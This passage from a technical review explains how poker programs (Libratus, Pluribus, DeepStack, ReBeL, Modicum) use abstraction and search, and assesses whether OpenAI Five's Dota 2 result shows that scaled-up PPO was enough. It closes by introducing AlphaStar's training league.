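These speed-ups should not all be multiplied, because researchers measured them on different games and against different baselines, and some of the methods work poorly together. For example, combining linear weighting with CFR+'s floor at zero did worse than either alone.

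### Grouping similar cards and bets

Even with these methods, heads-up no-limit hold'em is far too large to solve directly, so researchers use abstraction to reduce it to a smaller game. For Libratus, this cut the number of decision points from 10^161 to 10^12 (Brown and Sandholm, *Libratus*, 2017).

Card abstraction puts similar hands into one bucket and gives them the same strategy. For example, a king-high flush and a queen-high flush usually call for similar play. Libratus kept every hand separate in the first two betting rounds. In the third, it grouped 55 million possibilities into 2.5 million buckets, and in the fourth it grouped 2.4 billion into 1.25 million. Bet abstraction keeps only a few of the nearly 20,000 possible bet sizes. Libratus's designers chose most of the sizes from those that earlier poker programs commonly used.

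Pluribus's blueprint was much coarser, with 200 buckets in each round after the first. In the final round, an average bucket covered about 12 million distinct card situations, compared with roughly 1,900 for Libratus. The Pluribus blueprint included between one and 14 raise sizes, depending on the decision.

This helps to explain why Pluribus needed so little computation. Brown and Sandholm put Libratus's abstraction and blueprint at about 6 million core-hours, nearly 500 times as many as Pluribus's blueprint took. The total of 25 million that some accounts give includes 13 million for experiments and evaluation. Linear weighting and better pruning together account for an estimated factor of about six. Much of the rest probably came from Pluribus's coarser abstraction, but an exact split isn't possible because the programs played different games. Pluribus could use a rough blueprint because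 it worked out a finer strategy during play.

An equilibrium of the simplified game is not an equilibrium of poker. The best program that Zinkevich and colleagues built could lose at most 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, on average, to opponents confined to the same abstraction. They could not compute its maximum loss in the full game. They found a strategy that won 52.5 thousandths per hand from an earlier program, which also played a near-equilibrium of a simplified game. Their proof also assumes that players never forget what they have seen. Libratus's abstraction discards some information about earlier cards to make room for more detail about the current ones, so the proof does not strictly cover it.

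An opponent can exploit the program more easily through bet sizes. Suppose the pot holds $200 and the abstraction includes bets of $100 and $200, but the opponent bets $150. One common approach is to round the bet to a nearby size. If the program treats it as $100, it will call with any hand that has at least a 25% chance of winning, because a $100 call would make a final pot of $400. The call actually costs $150 for a final pot of $500, so it needs a 30% chance. The opponent can make this bet with strong hands and profit from calls that should have been folds. The program's record of the pot also stays wrong for the rest of the hand.

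Libratus rounded bets in this way during the first two rounds. Its overnight repairs added bet sizes, chosen by how often the professionals used them and how far they were from its existing sizes. In later rounds, Libratus and Pluribus responded to an unexpected bet by computing a new strategy that included it.

### More than two players

The proof that low regret leads to equilibrium applies only to games between two players with opposite payoffs. With three or more players, low regret still means that no fixed strategy would have done much better against what the others played. But two opponents may have tended to bet aggressively on the same iterations. Averaging each player's strategy separately loses that correlation, so the averages can be far from an equilibrium.

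If players compute equilibria separately, their combined strategies may also not form an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so players who aim for different ones will probably end up unevenly spaced.

CFR keeps some weaker guarantees in every finite game. Its average performance approaches that of the best single strategy in hindsight, and it learns to avoid any action that is always worse than some alternative. Neither property implies that a program will beat professionals. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that averaging strategies has no theoretical benefit in six-player poker, but Pluribus still kept a running average for the first betting round. For the later rounds, it averaged snapshots taken every 200 minutes.

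Pluribus's win shows that the method can work without the guarantee, but six-player poker may be a favourable case. Good players fold most hands early, so the later rounds often involve only two players, whose contest for the pot is close to a two-player zero-sum game. Poker also forbids collusion, and Brown and Sandholm told the professionals not to collude intentionally. The lack of a guarantee might matter much more in a game where players could gain by forming alliances.

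## Searching during play in poker

A blueprint gives many different hands the same strategy, so the poker programs work out a more detailed strategy during play for the situation they have reached. Chess-style search doesn't work in poker because a position has no fixed value.

### Why chess-style search fails

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors to demonstrate the problem. In this version, the stakes double if either player chooses Scissors. The equilibrium strategy is to play Rock 40% of the time, Paper 40% and Scissors 20%. Against that mixture, Rock loses one point 40% of the time and wins two points 20% of the time, so it averages zero, as do Paper and Scissors.

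As in the ordinary game, a search that looks one move ahead calculates a value of zero for all three actions, because it treats Player 2's strategy as fixed. It therefore cannot find the 40–40–20 mixture.

The right strategy can also depend on choices the players did not make. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, show this with a coin game. Player 1 sees how a coin lands and can sell it, gaining $0.50 if it is heads or losing $0.50 if it is tails. If Player 1 does not sell, Player 2 guesses the side, winning $1 from Player 1 if correct and losing $1 if wrong. Player 2 should guess heads 25% of the time, because playing on is then worth as much to Player 1 as selling, whichever side came up. If the two sale values are swapped, Player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time, even though Player 2 guesses only when Player 1 has not sold.

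### Libratus: giving the opponent a way out

Libratus mostly follows its blueprint in the first two betting rounds. From the third round on, it solves the subgame, which includes every way play could continue from the current public cards and betting, whatever private cards the players hold. In the subgame, it treats every hand separately.

The simplest approach, called unsafe subgame solving, is to assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint, work out which hands are likely and solve from there. In the coin game, suppose the blueprint has Player 1 play on three-quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. When Player 1 plays on, the coin is then heads 60% of the time, so Player 2 always guesses heads. Player 1 can exploit this by selling heads and playing on only with tails, for an average profit of $0.75.

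Libratus's safe method changes the problem that it solves:

1. The opponent receives a random hand, and Libratus's own hand is drawn from those its strategy would hold at this point.
2. The opponent can leave immediately with a payoff equal to the blueprint's estimate of what that hand is worth, or play on in the detailed subgame.
3. CFR+ solves this enlarged game, and Libratus uses its side of the solution.

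Because the opponent can choose to leave or play on with each hand, the solution has to defend against all of them and can't do well against likely hands by losing too much to the others. Brown and Sandholm proved that if the value estimates are wrong by at most Δ, the resulting strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the least exploitable strategy that changes play only in the subgames.

A rough blueprint can play poorly and still supply estimates that are useful for search. In a small poker game, Brown and Sandholm tested an abstraction only 0.02% of the size of the full game. Its strategy for the first player lost 112 mbb/game to a perfect opponent, compared with 37 for perfect play. But its estimate of the loss under perfect play was 35, close to the true value.

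Libratus also raises the leaving payoff for hands that the opponent could hold only after an earlier mistake. For example, the opponent should usually have folded the worst starting hand, a two and a seven of different suits, already, so the solution can concentrate on more plausible hands. Whenever the opponent makes a bet that the subgame doesn't include, Libratus solves a new subgame containing it, a process called nested subgame solving. Libratus used the unsafe method once, on first reaching the third round, and the safe method after that.

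### DeepStack: solving again before every action

DeepStack computes a new strategy for each decision instead of using a blueprint, and discards the strategy after acting. Moravčík and colleagues call this continual re-solving. Between decisions, DeepStack keeps two lists. The first is its range, the probability that it holds each possible hand given how it has played. The second gives a value for each hand the opponent might hold, and serves the same purpose as Libratus's leaving payoffs.

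After its own action, DeepStack updates its range and takes new opponent values from the strategy it has just computed. After a new public card, it removes the hands that are now impossible from its range and looks up the opponent values for that card. After the opponent acts, it changes neither, so it never has to round an unexpected bet to a familiar size.

Early in a hand, solving to the end would take too long, so DeepStack looks ahead no further than the end of the current round. From there, a neural network uses the pot, the public cards and both players' ranges to estimate the value of every hand each player could hold. The ranges change on every CFR iteration, so the program must run the network again each time. Limiting the depth cuts the number of decision points from 10^160 to at most 10^17, and considering only a few bet sizes cuts it to about 10^7.

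If the network's error is below ε and the program runs *T* iterations at each decision, DeepStack's exploitability is below

*k*₁ε + *k*₂/√*T*

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants that depend on the game. The guarantee assumes that the search considers every legal bet, so it does not cover the version that played the professionals.

Moravčík and colleagues also tested DeepStack against local best response, a program that has access to its opponent's strategy and picks the best immediate reply, assuming no further bets. This program could beat four leading abstraction-based programs by more than 3,000 mbb/game, four times what they would lose by folding every hand, but it lost to DeepStack by more than 350 mbb/game. A more sophisticated opponent might still find weaknesses in DeepStack.

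Brown and colleagues put DeepStack's training at more than a million core-hours, about 80 times as many as Pluribus's blueprint took. It needed so many partly because the network had to learn equilibrium values for any pair of ranges.

### Pluribus: letting players change strategy at the search limit

Pluribus also stops its search early, but it uses less computation to account for the rest of the hand. In the rock-paper-scissors variant, suppose Player 2 can choose among three continuation strategies when the search reaches its limit: always Rock, always Paper or always Scissors. Player 2 must choose without seeing Player 1's move. If Player 1 always plays Rock, Player 2 will choose to always play Paper. Only the 40–40–20 mixture leaves Player 2 with no profitable choice, so the search now finds the equilibrium.

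Brown and colleagues proved that this works in any two-player zero-sum game if the opponent has enough continuation strategies and the program knows their values against its own equilibrium strategy. In poker, fewer than ten were enough for strong play. The opponent chooses separately at each information set where the search stops, so ten strategies at each of 100 information sets allow 10^100 combinations.

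Pluribus uses four continuation strategies. One is the blueprint, and each of the other three multiplies the blueprint's probability of one action (folding, calling or raising) by five, then rescales the probabilities. Modicum, an earlier two-player program that tested the method, let only the opponent choose a continuation strategy, which tended to make Modicum play too cautiously. Pluribus lets every remaining player choose one, including itself.

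According to Brown and Sandholm, a search in Pluribus works as follows:

1. At the start of a betting round, Pluribus estimates the probability that each player holds each possible hand, using the blueprint or its previous search to interpret the betting.
2. It builds a subgame from the start of that round. Hands in the current round stay separate, but those in later rounds go into 500 buckets per round.
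3. If more than two players begin the second round, the search stops at the third round or after a second raise, whichever comes first. From the third round, it continues to the end of the hand.
4. CFR computes a strategy for the hands Pluribus might hold, and Pluribus then acts on the one it actually has.

If an opponent makes a bet that Pluribus didn't include in its search, Pluribus adds the bet and searches again from the start of the round. It keeps the probabilities fixed for actions it has already taken with its actual hand, but lets the opponents' strategies change throughout the round.

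This is a form of unsafe search, because Pluribus assumes that its opponents reached the current round by playing as it would. Starting each search from the beginning of the round reduces the risk. Brown and Sandholm accepted the remaining risk because careful unsafe search usually wins more than safe search in practice. It is also about four times as fast in six-player poker, because players fold most hands immediately and the program can ignore those hands. Each search took between one and 33 seconds, according to Facebook AI (2019).

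### ReBeL: learning through search

DeepStack learned from random situations, and Pluribus needed a blueprint computed without search. ReBeL, a later Facebook program, uses search to train itself. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains its approach with a simple card game. Each player receives one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. Now suppose only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, the player announces the probability of each action for every possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the player's real card.

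The two games are strategically identical if the players know each other's strategies, but in the referee's version nobody has private information. Everyone can calculate the same 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold. These probabilities and the public actions form a public belief state, which has a fixed value in a two-player zero-sum game, as a chess position does.

Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues (2019) proved in *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* that public information is necessary and sufficient for computing such values. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that a network given only the betting cannot produce a well-defined value, because the same bets mean different things under different strategies.

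In training, ReBeL uses CFR to solve the game a few moves ahead and its value network to estimate the value of positions at the search limit. The values the search produces become training examples for the network. ReBeL then moves to one of the positions at the limit and repeats the process until the hand ends. As the network improves, the search becomes more accurate, which in turn produces better training examples. In a perfect-information game, this method becomes similar to that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi.

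ReBeL also has a simple way to make search safe in two-player games. It stops CFR at a random iteration and assumes that everyone plays that iteration's strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a single search might return "always Rock", but that does no harm if it happens with the right probability. The average strategy over the random stopping points is close to equilibrium.

Learning from self-play was very important to ReBeL. In a simplified form of hold'em, Brown and colleagues found that a network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful, while one trained through self-play reached the same exploitability as about 125 iterations of CFR on the whole game. In full two-player hold'em, ReBeL beat Dong Kim, one of Libratus's opponents, by 165 mbb/game over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69. This is good evidence that ReBeL was stronger than Kim, but little evidence of how it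 compares with Libratus.

ReBeL needed much less poker knowledge than earlier programs, but training it took a lot of computation. It used up to 128 machines with eight GPUs each to generate training data, whereas Modicum's blueprint had taken only 700 core-hours.

### How much search improved play

Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability with and without search in simplified versions of hold'em. The flop games end after the second betting round and the turn game after the third. The table shows their strongest safe-search variant, which relaxes part of the theoretical guarantee. All figures are in mbb/game.

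| Game | Blueprint buckets | Without search | With search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small flop hold'em | 200 | 88.7 | 9.6 |
| Small flop hold'em | 30,000 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Large flop hold'em | 200 | 283.7 | 49.1 |
| Large flop hold'em | 30,000 | 41.4 | 8.8 |
| Turn hold'em | 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 |
| Turn hold'em | 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.7 |

In small flop hold'em, search with a 200-bucket blueprint did about as well as a 30,000-bucket blueprint alone, so search was worth roughly a 150-fold increase in buckets. In turn hold'em it was worth more than a 100-fold increase, since the smallest blueprint with search was only a third as exploitable as the largest without it. These ratios compare bucket counts in small games, so they don't show how much more training a full hold'em blueprint would need to match search.

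The Libratus paper gives figures ten times as high for what appears to be the same experiment in small flop hold'em. One of the papers probably has a misplaced decimal point, but the ratios are the same.

Unsafe search was less reliable than safe search. It had lower exploitability in small flop hold'em with 30,000 buckets, at 0.55 mbb/game, but in the large version it raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb/game. A separate experiment tested responses to a bet size missing from the abstraction. Rounding the bet gave an exploitability of 1,465 mbb/game, and safe nested solving reduced it to 119.

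In full two-player hold'em, researchers can only measure a program's results against particular opponents. Libratus and Modicum both played Baby Tartanian8, which won the 2016 computer poker competition using a blueprint that took about two million core-hours to compute. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Version | Result against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb/game) |
| --- | --- |
| Libratus, blueprint only | −8 ± 15 |
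| Libratus, with search | 63 ± 28 |
| Modicum, blueprint only | −57 ± 13 |
| Modicum, one fixed value at each search limit | −10 ± 8 |
| Modicum, several continuation strategies | 6 ± 5 |

Search improved Libratus's result by 71 mbb/game and Modicum's by 63. Professionals consider 50 a sizable margin. Without search, Libratus's blueprint was no better than the older program. Search moved Modicum from a clear loss to a narrow win. Modicum's blueprint took about 1/2,900 as many core-hours as its opponent's, although Modicum also needed a four-core processor during play.

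About three-quarters of Modicum's gain came without continuation strategies, but that doesn't show that chess-style search is sound in poker. Modicum solved to the end of the hand from the third round, so only the first two rounds needed estimated values. Its opponent, Baby Tartanian8, also played a fixed strategy and couldn't adapt to exploit the errors such search makes. When Brown and colleagues measured exploitability in flop hold'em, search with one fixed value was more exploitable than rounding an unexpected bet. With 16 values, it was almost as hard to exploit as if the original abstraction had included the bet.

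Pluribus has no comparable test. Brown and Sandholm judged that measuring each improvement separately would cost too much, especially against human players.

### Why Pluribus cost so much less than Libratus

About 6 million of Libratus's 15 million core-hours went into its abstraction and blueprint, so the 1,200-fold difference in the totals falls to about 480-fold for the blueprints alone. Linear weighting and better pruning account for an estimated factor of six, and the remaining factor of about 80 probably comes mostly from the coarser abstraction.

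The size of Pluribus's blueprint supports this. Pluribus encountered 414 million action sequences in training, and with 200 buckets for each, it would store about 83 billion regrets. At four bytes each, they would take about 330 GB, consistent with the reported memory use of under 512 GB. Libratus's abstraction had about 10^12 decision points, each with at least one regret, so it was at least 12 times as large. If decisions in Libratus offered three actions on average, it was about 36 times as large. CFR's running time tends to grow roughly in proportion to the game's size, so the difference in size could explain much of the factor of 80. Pluribus's training may also have stopped further from equilibrium.

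Search made the coarse abstraction usable. Pluribus follows its blueprint mainly in the first betting round, where the blueprint treats every distinct hand separately. In later rounds, the blueprint mostly provides starting beliefs and continuation strategies for the search. Search and abstraction therefore overlap in the computation they save, so counting them as separate factors would be misleading.

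Brown and Sandholm estimate that depth-limited search cut computing and memory by a factor of at least 100,000. That reduction cannot be a factor in the 1,200-fold fall, because it is relative to what six-player poker would have required without the new method. Facebook AI also reported that the older techniques could not handle the six-player game even with 10,000 times as much computing.

Modicum is a useful check because it played the same two-player game as Libratus. Its blueprint took 700 core-hours, about 8,600 times fewer than Libratus's, and used ordinary sampled CFR without linear weighting. Computation could therefore be cut enormously without the later improvements in regret minimisation. Modicum was probably weaker than Libratus, though, so some of the reduction probably came from accepting weaker play.

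Pluribus used far fewer cores than Libratus during a match, so it had not simply moved computation from training to play. Coarse buckets for later rounds and unsafe search helped keep its searches small.

### The cost of more hidden information

A hold'em player can hold any of 1,326 pairs of cards (52 × 51 ÷ 2). Pluribus keeps a probability for each pair and each player, or 7,956 numbers at a six-player table. A computer can easily store these, but the program also has to compute a strategy that is balanced across all the hands it might hold.

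Methods that learn values for beliefs also require a lot of computation. In two-player hold'em, such a network needs more than 2,000 inputs and produces more than 1,000 outputs. DeepStack reduced the inputs by grouping hands into 1,000 buckets. Modicum's experimental value network had only 34 inputs and four outputs, one for each continuation strategy. It also needed only one evaluation per position at the search limit, while a belief network might need about 500 as the strategy changed. However, Modicum's method depends on already having a good blueprint, and it needs more computation as the number of continuation strategies grows.

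ReBeL's input grows in proportion to the number of hands each player could hold. With four private cards instead of two, there are 270,725 possible hands, about 200 times as many. Brown and colleagues describe this growth as intractable for games such as Recon Chess, a form of chess in which the opponent's pieces are hidden and the players have very little knowledge in common.

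## OpenAI Five and the claim that scaled-up PPO was enough

OpenAI Five learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general algorithm that OpenAI had published in 2017 and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. It had nothing like the poker programs' methods for balancing a strategy across hidden possibilities.

A game of Dota 2 involves about 20,000 decisions, and many researchers, including the OpenAI team, expected games that long to require new methods such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to set larger goals as well as to carry them out. In June 2018, OpenAI announced that self-play, given sufficient scale and a reasonable way of exploring, had produced long-term planning "without fundamental advances, contrary to our own expectations". After OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OpenAI (2019) made the stronger claim that "the fundamental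 improvement we needed for this problem was scale".

The 2018 wording means only that existing methods were enough, given a lot of computing power. The 2019 wording suggests that the computing power was also necessary, which is much harder to show.

### The PPO objective

A policy-gradient method has to judge whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. In OpenAI Five, the network that chose actions also predicted the total future reward from the current situation, *V*. The surprise at one time step is

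δ = reward + γ × *V*(next situation) − *V*(current situation)

where γ, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. An action's advantage, *A*, is the surprise at that step plus the surprises at later steps, with steadily shrinking weights. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

A large update based on one batch of games can ruin a policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore limited how much the program gains by changing an action's probability. Let *r* be the action's new probability divided by its old one. PPO maximises the average over all time steps of

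min[*r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*]

where "clip" keeps *r* between the two limits. OpenAI Five used ε = 0.2. If a good action had a probability of 10%, raising it to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. For a bad action, the benefit stops at 8%. The minimum matters when an update goes the wrong way. If the good action has fallen to 5%, the objective counts the whole loss, so the next update pushes the probability back up.

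Clipping made a large difference in Schulman and colleagues' tests on seven simulated robotics tasks. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2, and the same method without clipping averaged −0.39. The full objective also penalises errors in *V* and gives a small bonus for varied actions, so that the policy doesn't settle on a narrow set of actions too early.

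### The training system

Training ran as a continuous loop between three main groups of machines:

1. Ordinary processors ran the games. At each time step, they sent about 16,000 values describing what a player could see to a group of GPUs.
2. Those GPUs ran the network on about 60 observations at a time and returned the actions.
3. After every 256 time steps, or 34 seconds of play, the game machines sent the results to the optimizer GPUs, which updated the network. They didn't wait for the game to finish.
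4. Each optimizer GPU drew about 120 samples of 16 consecutive time steps and calculated an update, and the system averaged the updates from all of them. With 1,536 GPUs, one batch contained 1,536 × 120 × 16 ≈ 2.9 million time steps. After every 32 updates, the optimizers released a new version of the network for use in the games.

The network had 159 million parameters, 84% of them in a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer. This layer carries information from one time step to the next, which helps the program keep track of what it can no longer see. A separate copy of the network, with identical parameters, controlled each of the five heroes.

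The current network played itself in 80% of games and an older version in the rest. Each older version had a score that determined how often it appeared, and the score fell whenever the current network beat that version. Training therefore favoured older versions that could still win. This arrangement was much simpler than AlphaStar's league.

The table compares the main run with two others that Berner and colleagues reported: Rerun (a second full training run) and the standard set-up for their small experiments.

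| | OpenAI Five | Rerun | Small experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPUs updating the network | 480–1,536 | 512 | 64 |
| GPUs choosing actions | 500–1,440 | 512 | 64 |
| CPUs running games | 80,000–172,800 | 51,200 | 6,400 |
| Time steps per batch | 1–3.1 million | 983,040 | 122,880 |

The reported total of 770 petaflop/s-days covers only the updates to the network's parameters. Berner and colleagues estimate that these updates accounted for about 30% of the cost, choosing actions for 30%, running the games for 30%, and other machines for 10%. At $1 per GPU-hour, the updates would have cost $2.2–6.6 million and the whole run roughly $7–22 million. The estimate of $4–13 million includes only the updates and the games.

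### What the team added to PPO

OpenAI Five was trained with shaped rewards, which gave it points for events during the game as well as for winning. A win earned five points, destroying an enemy barracks earned six, and each unit of gold earned 0.006, while a hero lost one point for dying. OpenAI's team chose these values at the start from its own knowledge of the game. It also subtracted the enemy's average reward from each hero's, so a gain for one side was always a loss for the other.

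A setting called team spirit, τ, controlled how far the heroes shared their rewards:

hero's final reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. In small experiments, low values worked better at first, probably because each hero got clearer feedback on its own actions.

The team also trained a small version that received a reward only for winning or losing. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. A hand-written program that could beat beginners rated about 105, and the version that beat the world champions rated 254. So PPO could learn a fair amount without shaped rewards. In the simpler one-against-one game, however, OpenAI found that training without them was about ten times slower and reached only semi-professional level. A similar slowdown would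 have stretched OpenAI Five's 180 days of training to about five years, so in practice the result needed shaped rewards.

The rewards also weaken the claim about long horizons. Many came soon after the actions that earned them, so the program didn't have to learn everything by tracing a win back through 20,000 decisions.

OpenAI randomised its training games by varying the heroes' starting strength, the line-ups and the items. It also varied the health of Roshan, a powerful monster that early versions would otherwise have learned to avoid permanently. In March 2017, the first one-against-one program beat other programs but played poorly against people, and it began beating people only after the team randomised its training games. A test player later found a way to win consistently, and more randomisation put a stop to it. These results suggest that some randomisation was necessary, although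 they did not come from controlled experiments.

The OpenAI Five team assigned heroes to particular lanes (the main paths between the bases) and penalised them for leaving, to stop all five from moving around together. This probably wasn't necessary, since a later test found little benefit.

In OpenAI Five, hand-written scripts chose which items to buy, which abilities to improve and which items to keep ready for use, and controlled the courier that delivers purchases. Berner and colleagues believe the program could have played better if it had learned these tasks, and describe the scripts as mostly left over from earlier stages of the project. But learning them might have been difficult. When the team let the network decide when to pay to revive a dead hero immediately, its overall skill fell until the team introduced the change gradually. During work on Rerun, an item that enemies can pick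 up when its owner dies caused the program's skill to decline, and it improved again after the team removed the item. The scripts saved engineering work, but they also supplied human knowledge that PPO might have struggled to acquire.

OpenAI Five also used some search before a match. The team calculated the system's predicted chance of winning for all 4.9 million possible line-ups, and a drafting program picked the hero with the best worst-case result. Chess-style search suits the draft because both sides can see the picks.

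OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and its win in April 2019 probably depended on that limit. OpenAI reported that when the team spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, the system's play with the new ones reached about the 95th percentile of human players but was improving too slowly to reach professional level before the match. In a small experiment, training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower, but that experiment covered only early training. The team also left out items that let a player control several units at once, to avoid extra engineering, and never tested how much difference those items would have made.

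The game and the program kept changing, so the team developed methods, which it called surgery, for transferring a trained network to a new version. To add an input, for example, it set the new connections to zero, so the network at first behaved exactly as before and could then learn to use the extra information. The team used surgery more than 20 times in ten months. It estimated that restarting after every major change would have taken 40 months, although it would probably have made fewer changes in that case. Surgery made the project practical, but Rerun showed that the final result didn't depend on it.

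### Rerun

After the match, the team trained a new network, called Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game and code. Training took about two months and 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, the latter roughly a fifth of the original total. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It was still improving when the team stopped training because it had reproduced the original result.

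Rerun greatly strengthens the claim that scaled-up PPO was enough, because the first success could have depended on a lucky sequence of changes over ten months. It also shows that 770 petaflop/s-days of compute was far more than PPO needed. The original network had levelled off at a lower skill level than Rerun, so repeated surgery may have held it back.

But Rerun started with everything the team had learned from the first run, including its rewards, network design and training settings. Its total therefore covers only the compute needed to repeat the result, which is less than the compute needed to work out how to get it. The 98% figure also comes from games against a closely related program, so it doesn't show that Rerun would beat people as often.

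### What the extra computing bought

Berner and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the full run with different settings, so they tested most of their choices in runs of about a week, with batches an eighth the size of Rerun's.

Increasing the batch to Rerun's size cut the number of updates needed to reach a TrueSkill rating of 175 by a factor of about 2.5. Since each update used eight times as much data and computing, reaching that rating took about 3.2 times as much of both (8 ÷ 2.5). At the smaller size, Rerun might have taken five months instead of two but used only a third of the computing. Some of the scale therefore made training faster, which matters when a match is approaching, but wasn't necessary for PPO to learn.

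The saving would probably have been smaller over a full run. Large batches seemed to help more as the program improved, and the team didn't adjust the learning rate for each batch size. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, 2018) offers an explanation for why the benefit would grow. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of the best direction for an update, and a larger batch helps only while much of that noise remains. The noise grows as a program gets better, and in Dota 2 the largest useful batch runs into the millions.

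Stale or repeated data did more damage than small batches. Using each sample two or three times roughly halved the speed of learning, and using it about eight times could prevent the program from learning to play competently. At first, the game machines sent data only after a whole game, by which time the network had gone through thousands of updates and the data was often useless or harmful. Even a delay of about eight versions of the network, or a few minutes, slowed training significantly. The final system kept the delay to about one version.

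Berner and colleagues concluded that in early training, high-quality data "matters even more than compute consumed". This is an important qualification to the claim about scale, because the same GPUs could train the model well or hardly at all, depending on the data they received. To improve the data, the team used each sample only once, which required enough machines to keep producing new games. Better data therefore partly meant more computing elsewhere in the system. OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years of Dota by the time of the match.

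PPO's designers intended it to make several passes over the same data, but OpenAI Five could hardly use this advantage. Other algorithms may tolerate reuse better. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) studies methods that learn how much each action is worth, and treats extra updates on the same amount of data as one way to use more compute. OpenAI Five may therefore have needed so many new games because of PPO and the training system, not because of Dota itself.

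### Long horizons

The horizon is roughly how far ahead rewards still count. It equals

*T* / (1 − γ)

where *T* is the length of a time step, 0.133 seconds. With γ = 0.9993, the horizon is about three minutes. Starting from a network already trained with that horizon, the team continued training with longer ones. The win rate rose up to the longest horizons tested, 6–12 minutes, although the gains became smaller. This is the most direct evidence that PPO could learn long-term plans. On a related measure, the time it takes for a reward's weight to fall by half, the original PPO paper had gone no further than half a second, while the 2018 version of OpenAI Five reached five minutes.

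*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) helps explain why more data was enough. When a reward could be due to any of many earlier actions, most of the credit goes to actions that had nothing to do with it, which adds noise to each update. In the paper's simplified model, this noise grows linearly with the horizon. A larger batch can offset the noise, so doubling an already long horizon should roughly double the data required. If the data requirement had grown exponentially instead, no cluster could have supplied enough.

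They tested this on a toy task in which a program identifies handwritten digits and receives an immediate reward for each correct answer. By changing how the algorithm assigned credit, they could lengthen the horizon without changing the task. The amount of data needed to reach 99% accuracy grew roughly as predicted. The task requires no exploration, however, whereas a Dota player may have to stumble on a useful plan before any reward can reinforce it. Shaped rewards and randomised games helped OpenAI Five explore.

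Hilton and colleagues also trained PPO on one-on-one Dota with networks of many sizes. Performance improved predictably with network size and the amount of play, which supports OpenAI's confidence in scale. But the learning was very inefficient. They roughly estimated that even a network of unlimited size would need 100 to 1,000 times as much play as a person to reach the same level.

### Sufficient, but not shown to be necessary

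OpenAI Five and Rerun show that PPO with shaped rewards, randomised training and some scripted decisions was enough to reach the top level of a restricted version of Dota 2. None of these additions was a fundamental advance in learning algorithms, so the 2018 claim holds up well. But "scaled-up PPO" doesn't fully describe what the team built. OpenAI said that achieving and using the scale took most of the research effort.

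The evidence that Dota required this much computing is weak, because nobody trained a different algorithm on the game at a similar scale. Early in the project, the team considered other policy-gradient methods, Q-learning (which estimates the value of each action) and evolutionary strategies, and PPO was the first to show progress. That was a good reason to choose it, but we don't know how the others would have performed with more work or more machines.

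OpenAI's own evidence for scale was a comparison between its 2019 version and the one that had lost to professionals in August 2018. The 2019 version was trained with eight times as much compute and won 99.9% of games against the older one. Days after the losses, the team had also increased scale by doubling the width of the LSTM layer, but it later added new inputs and actions, which don't count as scale. The two versions also played on the latest edition of Dota, on which only the newer one had trained. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) had credited the one-against-one program's progress to new features and better algorithms as well as scale.

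*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports more than 400,000 GPU-hours of language-model training experiments. Some training recipes levelled off at higher performance than others, while many detailed choices mainly affected how much compute it took to get there. Language models are very different from Dota programs, but the distinction applies to both. A proper comparison of algorithms might have found one that matched OpenAI Five with much less compute, or one that kept improving after PPO levelled off.

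Simple algorithms have continued to benefit from scale. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained A2C, an older relative of PPO, on Craftax, a single-player game of fighting and exploring. With 10^19 FLOP, it scored 54.0%, beating the previous record of 20.6%, though it used 135 billion frames of play while the earlier program used 4 billion. Like the Dota team, they scaled up only one algorithm. Over a range of budgets, a smaller network beat a larger one, and they doubt that a single scaling law applies to every game.

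Testing whether PPO was necessary in Dota would require training a second algorithm at the scale of Rerun, after tuning it separately. Rerun alone used more than 1,000 GPUs and 51,200 CPUs for about two months.

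## AlphaStar's league of training opponents

OpenAI Five trained mostly against its current self, whereas DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league with 12 learning agents, nine of which were trained only to find weaknesses in other agents. DeepMind used a league because StarCraft strategies can form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### Why beating the latest version is not enough

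*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two extreme kinds of game. In a transitive game, the difference between two players' ratings decides the result. An agent that beats its previous version therefore also beats everything that version could beat, so self-play leads to steady progress. In a cyclic game, each player's wins against some opponents are offset by losses to others, so no player is better overall. Most games are a mixture, and the paper proves that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

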